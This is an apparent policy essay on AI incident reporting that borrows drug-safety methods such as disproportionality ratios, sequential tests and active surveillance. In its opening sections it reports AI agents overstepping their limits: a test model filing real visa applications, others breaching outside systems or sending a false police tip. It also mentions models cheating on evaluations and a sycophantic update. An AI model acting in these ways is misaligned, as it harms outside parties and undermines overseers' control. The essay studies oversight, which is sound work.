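An Anthropic model caused a much milder incident. Hoefer describes a test in which the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

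Going by Hoefer's account, this incident would not be reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. It also led to none of the EU's four outcomes. A rule copied from drug safety would probably not require an urgent report either, because the behaviour was unexpected but not serious.

The new federal guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's controls. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, which the guidance treats as a different problem. Under this definition, the company has to decide whether the agent crossed a boundary, which is easier than deciding whether the world has become more dangerous.

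### The case for wider duties

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI noted that the public had learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and voluntary statements by AI companies, even though several places already had reporting laws. The brief also calls for developers to preserve specified data and show that they have fixed the problem, and for independent investigations of the most serious cases.

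American medical device law offers a precedent for reporting near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt the first time. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, since agents with the same abilities could have broken into a hospital.

Internal use matters because developers usually run their most capable models before anyone else does. Arnold and Llerena add that developers may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* reproduces the rule). But these summaries cover what a company thinks could happen, so they may leave out what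 its agents have already done.

Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

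A legal deadline wouldn't have prevented every delay. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline runs from the day of discovery, as it does in California, a company can meet it and still leave the victim uninformed for more than two months. Drug companies also have a duty to look for cases to report. In Europe, for example, they must search the medical literature at least once a week. An AI law could similarly require developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a few days of each test.

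GovAI also suggests a trial of "safe harbor" rules, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawmakers would need to protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes, or a careless company could escape liability by reporting promptly.

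### The case for narrow duties

Drug companies that fear punishment for missing a case tend to report anything that might qualify, which is known as defensive reporting. In 2015 the FDA's cancer office checked 160 randomly chosen urgent reports from drug trials and found only 22 informative. The office had been receiving more than 17,000 such reports a year, and someone had to read each one to find the informative ones.

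AI agents could produce far more reports. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a rule that covered every attempt might require a report after almost every difficult test. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers' monitoring already produces many alerts, which people must sort into real incidents and false alarms. They also note that nobody has settled where one incident ends and the next begins. The Hugging Face breach could therefore count as one incident or 700, and the visa applications as one, two or 20.

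The burden would be greatest for small companies, because they have fewer lawyers and engineers. California responded by giving lighter duties to developers with less revenue. The cut-off was $100 million in an earlier Assembly analysis and $500 million in the final law.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If the law doesn't also require an assessment of a certain standard, the company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

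These are good reasons to limit urgent reports, but they don't justify leaving out near misses altogether. Drug regulators handle the same problem with two speeds, and Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI, with a brief notice at first and the details later. A workable law might have three parts:

- **Within 72 hours:** a brief notice if a system causes a listed harm, or acts on an outside person's or company's systems without permission. This would apply during tests too.
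- **Within 30 days:** a full report on each of those incidents, with everything that resulted from the same fault counted as one.
- **Every three months:** counts of the attempts that the company's own controls stopped, with a short description of any new kind.

Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to send a notice about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic about the visa forms. Companies would only have to count cases in which an agent cheated on a test without leaving its sandbox. A small company with no incidents would have very little to write.

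### Ordinary consumer harms

The three American state laws would not require reports of most of the harms that chatbot users are likely to experience. In the invented report about the pharmacy's chatbot and the boy's ibuprofen overdose, nobody stole a model's weights, no developer lost control of a model, the chatbot deceived nobody, and one kidney injury is far from a catastrophe. Nobody would have to report the case to the state even if the boy had died. OpenAI also would not have had to report the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 if these laws had been in force.

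The EU's definition is broader, because serious harm to one person's health is enough. Article 55 could cover the boy's injury if the pharmacy's chatbot used one of the most powerful models, but the model's developer would first have to learn of it, probably from the pharmacy. The EU's rules, too, would usually not cover harms that don't put anyone in hospital, such as a ruined friendship or a growing delusion.

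The frontier laws are also limited by model size. A chatbot built on a smaller model can give the same wrong dose, but its maker has no duty under these laws. Matias and Zhang criticize New York's reliance on computing power for this reason, and would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want businesses that deploy a model to have reporting duties. Once people can download a model and run it themselves, its original developer can't see what goes wrong.

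California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243. From July 2027, their operators must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts may reveal something about how many users are in distress, but they won't show whether a chatbot made anyone's distress worse.

A state that wanted to cover consumer harms could start with the drug rule's list of serious outcomes and require only a suspicion that the chatbot contributed. The rule's "unexpected" requirement would be harder to adapt, because a drug has an official label that lists its known reactions and no chatbot has an equivalent. The European drug rule would be easier to copy, since it covers every serious case, expected or not.

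## Finding signals by comparing report proportions

A successful reporting scheme soon collects more reports than anyone can read closely, so reviewers need a way to decide which combinations of product and harm to examine first. For drugs, the usual method is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Reviewers can do this without knowing how many people use each product, which makes the method easy to apply but also causes many of its weaknesses.

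### The two-by-two table

The reviewer picks one product and one harm, then sorts every report in the database into four cells.

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the harm's share of the top row divided by its share of the bottom row:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

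Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this ratio in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using Britain's Yellow Card reports. Their example was rifabutin, an antibiotic that doctors gave to people with HIV to prevent a bacterial infection. Some patients developed uveitis, which the CDC's *Uveitis Associated with Rifabutin Therapy* describes as eye inflammation that causes pain, redness and sometimes permanent loss of vision.

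The British database listed 55 reactions to rifabutin, and 41 of them (75%) were uveitis. For all other drugs, uveitis accounted for 754 of 592,712 reactions, or 0.13%. The PRR was therefore about 586. Doctors already knew about this reaction, but the calculation showed that a strong link can stand out in very few reports.

Evans and his co-authors flagged a combination of drug and reaction if it met three conditions:

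- at least 3 cases
- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what the reviewer would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated. For each cell, the reviewer squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the four results. For a single combination chosen in advance, chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about 5% of the time.

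The researchers applied these conditions to 15 new drugs with many reports, and flagged 481 drug-reaction combinations from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 combinations, needed further investigation. The main attraction of the method is that a small team can manage a list of this length.

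### An AI example, calculated three ways

Suppose an office collects reports about AI assistants that can act on a user's behalf. Of its 1,000 reports about assistant A, 40 concern purchases the user did not authorize. Of its 19,000 reports about all other assistants, 190 concern such purchases. These purchases account for 4% of the reports about A and 1% of the reports about the others, so the PRR is 4.0. Chi-squared is about 75, far above the threshold.

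Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (40 × 18,810) ÷ (960 × 190) ≈ 4.1

The ROR is close to the PRR when the harm makes up a small share of each product's reports. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For rifabutin, the ROR is about 2,300, nearly four times the PRR, because most of the drug's reports were about uveitis.

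The 95% confidence interval for the ROR comes from its logarithm:

ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For assistant A, the square root is 0.177, which gives an interval from 2.9 to 5.8. About 80% of the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, the 40 purchase reports, so collecting thousands more reports about other products would barely narrow the interval. A common rule is to flag a combination if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three cases.

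The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with an expected number. Unauthorized purchases make up 230 of all 20,000 reports, or 1.15%. If A were typical, about 11.5 of its 1,000 reports would concern purchases. The IC is a logarithm to base 2, with half a report added to each count:

IC = log₂[(40 + 0.5) ÷ (11.5 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.8

An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Analysts usually flag a combination when the lower limit of the IC is above 0. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives this limit as IC − 3.3 ÷ √(a + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (a + 0.5)^1.5. For assistant A, the limit is 1.2.

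### Why small counts need shrinkage

Adding half a report makes almost no difference to A's result, but it changes the result a lot for rare harms. Suppose a little-used assistant has one report of a harm, and the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but it depends on a single report that might be a mistake. Adding half a report to both numbers lowers the ratio to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9. The lower limit of the IC is −2.2, so the reviewer doesn't flag the harm.

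If the office had 100 reports and expected 1, the raw ratio would also be 100, but the adjusted ratio would be 67 and the lower limit of the IC would be 5.7. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it moves ratios towards 1. The effect is strongest when there is little evidence.

*Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, explains that in the Bayesian approach the analyst starts by assuming the product and the harm are probably unrelated, then lets the data gradually override that assumption. Without this starting assumption, a few chance reports of a rare event can easily produce a false alarm.

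Shrinkage can also delay the discovery of a real harm, though usually not by much. In the example with 0.01 expected reports, a second report would leave the lower limit just below 0, and a third would raise it to 0.7. For very rare harms, the IC therefore works much like the rule that requires at least three cases. People should still read a single report of a death without waiting for two more.

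### How one product can hide another's harm

Now suppose a popular video shows another assistant, product B, buying a stranger's entire wish list. Over the following weeks, 400 people report unauthorized purchases by B. Products other than A now have 590 purchase reports out of 19,400, or about 3%. Nothing about A has changed, but its PRR falls to 1.3.

| Measure | Rifabutin and uveitis | Assistant A before the video | Assistant A after the video |
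|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 586 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Chi-squared | 22,740 | 75 | 2.9 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 2,300 (1,250 to 4,240) | 4.1 (2.9 to 5.8) | 1.3 (0.96 to 1.8) |
| IC (lower limit) | 6.2 (5.7) | 1.8 (1.2) | 0.4 (−0.2) |

After the video, A fails every test. This effect is called masking, and using a different statistic doesn't fix it, because all three statistics compare A with the same inflated background.

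*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a drug study from October 2026, measured how strong masking can be in American reports of osteonecrosis, in which bone tissue dies. The researchers calculated RORs for 34 drugs that they didn't expect to cause it. Without masking, these should have been around 1, but all 34 were lower, with a median of 0.16. At that level, a drug that quadrupled the odds of such a report would have an ROR of about 0.64, so nobody would flag it.

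Steroids, bone-strengthening drugs and HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits added the most to the background. Removing reports on the last two groups, which accounted for 58% of all cases, raised the median to 0.38. Removing steroids as well raised it to 0.44. The correction was only partial because many other drugs were still adding to the background.

Such strong masking may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier work that found important masking to be uncommon in large databases and mostly limited to rarely reported events. Methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the reports in the paper's comparison of ADHD drugs, so the researchers repeated the analysis against all children's reports and still found no strong signal for it.

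An AI database would be more vulnerable because it would start small and get most of its reports from a few very popular products. The office could routinely repeat each analysis without the product that has the most reports of the harm. In the invented case, suppose B had 2,000 reports before the video, including 20 about purchases. Leaving out all of B's reports gives a background of 170 purchase reports out of 17,000, and A's PRR returns to 4.0.

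Complaints about a product's other problems can also hide a harm. If A's developer introduced an irritating new voice and 3,000 people complained, purchases would make up 40 of A's 4,000 reports, or 1%, and the PRR would be 1.0. In *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, infections dominated the reports, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis without the reports that mentioned an infection. The AI office could likewise repeat its analysis without the complaints about the voice.

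### Publicity, duplicates and too many tests

Publicity can also create a signal. B's PRR for unauthorized purchases rose from about 0.9 before the video to 15 afterwards, which could happen without any change in B's behavior. Some of the new reports might describe real harms that people hadn't thought to report earlier, so the office shouldn't discard them, but it can't treat the increase as evidence that B got worse.

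*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes three versions of this problem. Reports of a reaction tend to increase once it becomes known (the notoriety effect). They may also increase for similar drugs (the spillover effect). Reports about a new drug often peak soon after launch and then decline (the Weber effect). AI products would probably show all three effects, and frequent updates could keep some products permanently in the early period of heavy reporting.

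Harms that attract publicity also differ from those that don't. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which drew wide attention on Twitter, with reports on Reddit of people developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of use. Those reports led to magazine articles but no similar public response from OpenAI, perhaps partly because restoring an old version would not have solved the problem.

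Duplicate reports are a more routine problem, since three reports of a single event are enough to meet the three-case minimum. In *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, researchers downloaded 21.6 million records from the FDA's drug database and removed 3.4 million duplicates (about 16%) by keeping only the latest record for each case number. This removes old versions of the same report, but it doesn't catch an event that two people reported under different case numbers.

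Making many comparisons also produces false signals. An office that tracked 500 AI products and 200 kinds of harm would have 100,000 combinations to test. Even if no product had an unusual share of any harm, about 2,300 combinations would have a raised ratio and a chi-squared of at least 4 by chance. The other two conditions would eliminate many of these, but the office would repeat the tests every month, and each round could produce new false signals. The office should expect most weak signals to be false alarms and should start with the ones that involve serious harm.

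### How well the ratios find known drug harms

Researchers can test these methods on drug reactions that doctors already know about. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues did this for PROTECT, a European research project, in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (2015). They compiled known reactions for 220 products and tested 15 algorithms, based on five disproportionality methods, in seven databases. Four belonged to drug companies, one was national and two were international.

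For each month's data, the researchers calculated how many of the known reactions an algorithm flagged (sensitivity) and how many of its flags were known reactions (precision). The choice of statistic hardly affected the performance an office could achieve, but the choice of threshold affected it greatly. A lower threshold finds more reactions but raises more false alarms. An AI office can therefore use whichever statistic its staff understand best, and should spend its time on setting the thresholds.

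Precision fell as products got older, whichever method the researchers used. Performance also varied between databases, so Candore and colleagues advise each organization to test the methods on its own data. An AI office would first need a list of confirmed harms to test against, and nobody has one yet.

Another common test uses a reference set from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* describes it as 398 pairs of drugs and outcomes. The outcomes are heart attack, acute kidney failure, acute liver injury and bleeding from the upper digestive tract. Some pairs are real reactions, and others are controls with no known link.

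A good method gives the real pairs higher scores than the controls. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested two Bayesian methods on FDA reports from 2004 to 2009.

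| Method | 158 OMOP pairs | 1,148 pairs from SIDER, a database of labelled side effects |
|---|---|---|
| IC | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| EBGM, another ratio with shrinkage | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| IC combined with a model of how drugs are related | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These scores are poor, but the OMOP outcomes may be unusually hard for this kind of method, because heart attacks and kidney failure are common among older patients, and their doctors may not suspect a drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the method as most useful for rare, unpredictable reactions that are often due to drugs. Uveitis after rifabutin fits that description much better than a heart attack does.

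Tests on known reactions can also overstate how well a method works. Once a warning appears on a label, doctors may report the reaction more often, and the test then counts it as a success when the method detects a reaction that was already known. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* helps by letting researchers run each test with only the reports available at the end of a given year.

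Despite these weaknesses, reports lead to official warnings. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a review of 228 American drug safety communications. For 87 of them, or 38%, the initial signal came from the FDA's report database, more than from any other source. Reviewers also find signals by reading individual cases, so the 38% doesn't show how many signals came from the ratios.

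By analogy, the ratios would probably work better for harms that people readily blame on AI, such as a purchase nobody asked for, than for harms with many other causes, such as depression or a failed exam.

### Why a ratio of reports is not a risk

The PRR calculation doesn't include the number of users or purchases, so a PRR of 4.0 does not mean that A's users are four times as likely to suffer an unauthorized purchase. If A caused ten times as much harm of every kind as its competitors, each harm could still make up the same share of A's reports as of theirs, and every PRR would then be 1.

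The ratio can rise because a product improves. In the example of the irritating voice, A had a PRR of 1.0 for unauthorized purchases. If the developer fixed the voice and the complaints about it stopped, the PRR for later reports would rise to 4.0, although the number of unauthorized purchases had not changed. A reviewer who read the ratio as a measure of risk would wrongly conclude that the update had quadrupled A's risk of making unauthorized purchases.

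Under-reporting doesn't distort the ratio if people report the same percentage of harms, say 5%, for every product and every type of harm, because the percentage cancels out. It can distort the ratio when the percentage differs. For instance, A might have a report button beside each receipt, while its competitors hide theirs in a menu. A would then receive more reports about purchases even if it bought things no more often than they did.

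### The flood of weak papers

Anyone can download the FDA's drug reports, and software calculates thousands of ratios in minutes. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes a large recent increase in papers based on this method. Several contained "spin", meaning they treated the ratios as proof that a drug caused a reaction, as a measure of how often a reaction happens, or as a way to rank drugs by risk. Such papers may frighten patients into stopping a treatment they need.

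Papers can define even basic terms differently. The study of atropine eye drops gives the same formula for the ROR and the IC, except for a logarithm. That formula compares observed reports with expected ones, so it isn't the usual odds ratio, and readers can't safely compare the study's RORs with those from other papers.

Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a guideline called READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes the guideline's checklist, which has 14 items for the paper and four for its abstract. The guideline covers how researchers should report an analysis, not how they should carry it out. A researcher could therefore complete the checklist for a badly designed study, though readers would find the flaws more easily.

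It is not yet clear whether the guideline helps. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls its value in reducing false positives speculative and suggests that the guideline's authors could have tested it on already published papers.

Some researchers already use the ratios more carefully. *Uveitis in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* used FDA reports to look for signals among seven drugs, then studied three of them in nationwide insurance claims, which include patients who never had a reaction. The researchers also decided in advance how to group the dictionary terms for uveitis, so they couldn't pick the grouping that gave the most striking result.

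AI incident databases would be just as easy to misuse. An office that publishes incident data could reduce misuse by printing a warning beside every ratio and asking researchers to state how many combinations they tested.

### What AI reports would need

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents or of reports on AI medical devices. The news events in the well-known incident collections are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that gathers individual reports about a particular AI system and looks for patterns in them.

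Reports on AI medical devices are a more promising source because they name a product. But most of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined concerned just two types of device, so comparing a device with "all other devices" would mostly mean comparing it with those two.

The method can also be used for products other than drugs. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied it to cosmetics. For five of the main signals, the researchers checked how many of the reports came from the most frequently named product and how many came from the five most frequently named. An AI office should make the same check, because most of the reports behind a signal about "shopping assistants" may concern a single brand.

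To use the method, the office would need consistent codes for products and harms, because a harm split between two codes may have too few reports under either to be noticed. The product codes should also let reviewers combine versions of a product when there are few reports.

Comparing report proportions would also require enough reports about each product. If a harm makes up 1% of reports in general but 4% of one product's, that product needs about 75 reports before reviewers can expect three cases. If the harm makes up only 2% of the product's reports, it takes about 400 for chi-squared to reach 4, and even then the harm would fall short of that threshold about half the time. For a harm that makes up 0.1% of reports in general and 0.2% of the product's, it takes about 4,000 reports. Many small AI products would never receive that many.

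The hardest choice is the comparison group. Suppose that 15,000 of the 19,000 reports about other assistants concern chatbots that can't spend money. All 190 purchase reports then come from the other 4,000 reports, where they make up 4.75%. Compared with those 4,000 reports, A's PRR is 0.84 instead of 4.0. The original signal appeared only because A is a shopping assistant and most of the comparison reports were about chatbots that can't buy anything.

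Drug researchers have the same difficulty. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested PRRs that compare a drug with others in the same area of medicine. The paper also mentions a proposal to leave out chemotherapy drugs when studying vomiting caused by other drugs, because chemotherapy causes so much of it. But a narrow comparison can hide real harms. Some earlier studies, mostly of vaccines, missed more reactions when they changed the comparison group.

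If reviewers compared AI shopping assistants only with one another, they would miss a fault that affects all of them. The office should therefore calculate both ratios, one against all products and one against similar products. If only the first is high, the whole category may have a problem, or the harm may be one that only such products can cause. If both are high, that would suggest a problem with the individual product.

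### Testing after every report

An office that checks its ratios every month has to wait until the month ends to spot a signal, and each check raises its risk of a false alarm. Sequential tests let reviewers check after every report while still controlling the false alarm rate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops such tests to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others.

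The tests compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If people over 65 make up 10% of an assistant's users, reviewers might ask whether this group sends more than 20% of the reports. The reviewers choose this factor of 2, called β, in advance.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the group starts with 1 point. Each report from someone over 65 multiplies the points by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies them by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The chance of ever reaching 290 points in a fair game is at most 1 in 290, so reviewers can look at the score as often as they like.

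The threshold of 290 comes from testing 29 groups with an overall false alarm rate of 10%, since 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290. If the group really sent 40% of the reports, it would typically reach 290 points after about 56 reports. The full version also adjusts the size of the bet after each report.

The researchers applied their tests to past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, when many of them had only just become eligible for vaccination or were not yet eligible.

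This task was easier than the one a real office would face, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and had national data on who had received the vaccine. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than other people, so the alarm alone would not have shown that the vaccine caused the cases.

Groups may also differ in how readily they report harms. To account for this, Dai, Gradu and colleagues assume that the fraction of real harms a group reports is at most b times the average. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its risk is then at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40% above average.

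That assumption can easily fail. The researchers simulated complaints from about 183,000 people whom three large lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. In the simulation where everyone complained, one of the 115 groups sent 2.3 times as many reports per real harm as the average. With β at 1.8, the guaranteed minimum risk for such a group would be 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or 0.78, times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm.

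In practice, the test did better than this worst case. The first group it flagged did have a higher risk on average, even when the people with the worst finances complained most. The choice of β greatly affected speed. When people with healthy finances complained most, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports with β at 1.2 and 16,425 with β at 1.8. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the mathematics allows.

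An AI developer could adapt the test to its own releases by giving a new model version to 10% of its users and checking whether they sent more than 10% of the reports. Choosing those users at random would make their reporting habits less likely to differ from other users', though those who noticed the change might still complain more. The developer would catch a sudden problem sooner than with a monthly comparison, provided that users reported it.

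### How the FDA publishes potential signals

American law requires the FDA to tell the public about signals before it has finished investigating them. A 2007 law required the agency to screen its drug reports every two weeks and publish a quarterly list of any new potential signals of serious risk. In 2016 Congress dropped the two-week interval but kept the quarterly list.

According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, staff regularly examine the reports and enter potential signals in a tracking system. The quarterly list gives each product, the potential signal and any action that followed. A listing means that the agency is evaluating a possible risk. It doesn't mean that the FDA has found the drug responsible or is advising patients to stop taking it.

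Each signal appears in the quarter when staff first identify it, and the entry stays on the page until the evaluation ends. The FDA may decide no action is necessary, ask for more data, require a label change or a risk management plan, or suspend or withdraw the drug. The list covers only drugs and biologics, so it doesn't include signals about AI medical devices.

An AI office could publish a similar list. The entry for assistant A might read "unauthorized purchases; under evaluation; compared with other assistants that can make purchases". Users could then check their own accounts, and the developer would find it harder to ignore the problem. A false alarm could hurt the developer, so the office would need to publish its conclusion as prominently as the original entry.

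Publishing the list would also affect later reports, because some users would check their purchases only because they had read about A. The office should therefore save a copy of the data the day before it publishes and calculate the ratio from that copy.

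## Measuring exposure so that reports become rates

Suppose an office receives 100 reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot in one year and 200 in the next. If people used the chatbot three times as much in the second year, the rate of reports per use fell by a third. If they used it the same amount, the rate doubled. Reviewers can compare report proportions without data on use, but they can't tell from the proportions which of these happened.

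The answer also depends on the unit of exposure. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up. Suppose the number of users stayed the same, each sent 50% more messages, and incidents rose by 30%. Incidents per user would rise 30%, but incidents per message would fall 13%. A parent deciding whether a child should use the product would want the rate per user, while an engineer checking whether the answers had improved would want the rate per message.

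### How medicine counts use

Pharmacies and insurers record most prescriptions, so drug reviewers seldom have to guess how many people took a drug. The 2007 law that required the FDA to publish potential signals also required it to build a system for searching such records. That system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and went into full operation in 2016. It is a form of active surveillance, which means searching records of a known population for harms instead of waiting for reports.

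Insurers and health systems keep their own data and convert a copy into a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them a program that, for example, counts stomach bleeds among new users of a drug. Each organization runs the program on its own computers and returns only the totals, so the FDA gets counts of both harms and users without receiving patients' records.

The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding after it approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010. All blood thinners cause bleeding, and new drugs tend to attract more reports than old ones. In 2012 the FDA used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older standard drug. There were 1.6 cases of bleeding in the stomach or intestines per 100,000 days of dabigatran use, compared with 3.5 for warfarin.

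That comparison did little to account for differences between the patients. In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of Medicare patients aged 65 and over, which matched the two groups on age, illness and other characteristics. Dabigatran users had fewer strokes and much less bleeding in the brain, but about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Even when use is counted correctly, comparing rates can still mislead if one product's users are younger or healthier than another's.

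The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up with several health care organizations in 1990, covers fewer people but has more detailed records. It links vaccination dates to later diagnoses for more than 10 million people, and analysts can check for new problems every week. In 2008 they found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more seizures with fever in toddlers than separate injections, about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses. Doctors might not have suspected the vaccine, since toddlers often have such seizures during ordinary infections.

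### Comparing observed cases with expected ones

Reviewers who have no comparison product can ask how many cases they would see if the product had no effect:

expected cases = background rate × number of people × length of time

The background rate comes from similar people who don't use the product, or from the years before it existed. If reviewers expect 2 cases and observe 7, the observed-to-expected ratio is 3.5.

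Datalink analysts can check this ratio every week, but if each check had a 5% risk of a false alarm, 20 checks of the same growing set of data would have a combined risk of about 25%. They have therefore used sequential tests, with one threshold for the whole monitoring period. A common version calculates this score whenever there are more cases than expected:

c × ln(c ÷ e) − (c − e)

Here c is the number of cases so far and e is the expected number. If the analysts plan to stop when e reaches 10, a threshold of about 3.5 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. With 2 expected cases, 7 observed cases give a score of 3.8 and raise an alarm, but 6 give only 2.6. Six would have been enough if the analysts had planned to check only once.

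### The clotting signal for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021) describes six women aged 18 to 48 who had developed blood clots in veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the overall rate was less than one case per million doses.

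*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 21 April, doctors at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases of clots with low platelets among recipients of 7.98 million doses. Thirteen of the patients were women under 50. The rate in that group was 7.0 cases per million doses, and among women aged 30 to 39 it was 11.8.

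These are reporting rates, but they allow a rough observed-to-expected comparison. Thirteen cases at 7.0 per million imply about 1.86 million doses for women aged 18 to 49. Symptoms began within 15 days in every case, so the time at risk was at most about 76,000 person-years (1.86 million × 15 ÷ 365). Even if 3 in 100,000 young women a year had this kind of brain clot without a vaccine, which is a high estimate, reviewers would expect only about 2 cases in that time. At least 10 of the 13 women had one, and any under-reporting would make the real number higher. Ordinary cases rarely involve low platelets as well, so the expected number of cases with both was much lower than 2.

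A rate also let the CDC's advisers compare harm with benefit. They estimated that a million doses for women aged 18 to 49 would cause about 7 clotting cases and prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19. For older women, they estimated that the same number of doses would cause 1 clotting case and prevent 2,454 admissions and 394 deaths. On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a new warning about clots.

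The figures changed as more cases came in. The August figures below are from *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022).

| Group | Cases per million doses by 21 April | Cases per million doses by 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 49 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Men | 0 | 2.2 |
| Everyone | 1.9 | 3.8 |

By the end of August there were 54 confirmed cases, including 8 deaths, from 14.1 million doses. Thirty-nine of the 54 patients had received the vaccine before the pause, but reviewers had confirmed only 15 cases by 21 April. The early rates were therefore based on less than 40% of the cases from those doses, and they made the vaccine look almost free of this risk for men and older women. In December the advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over this one.

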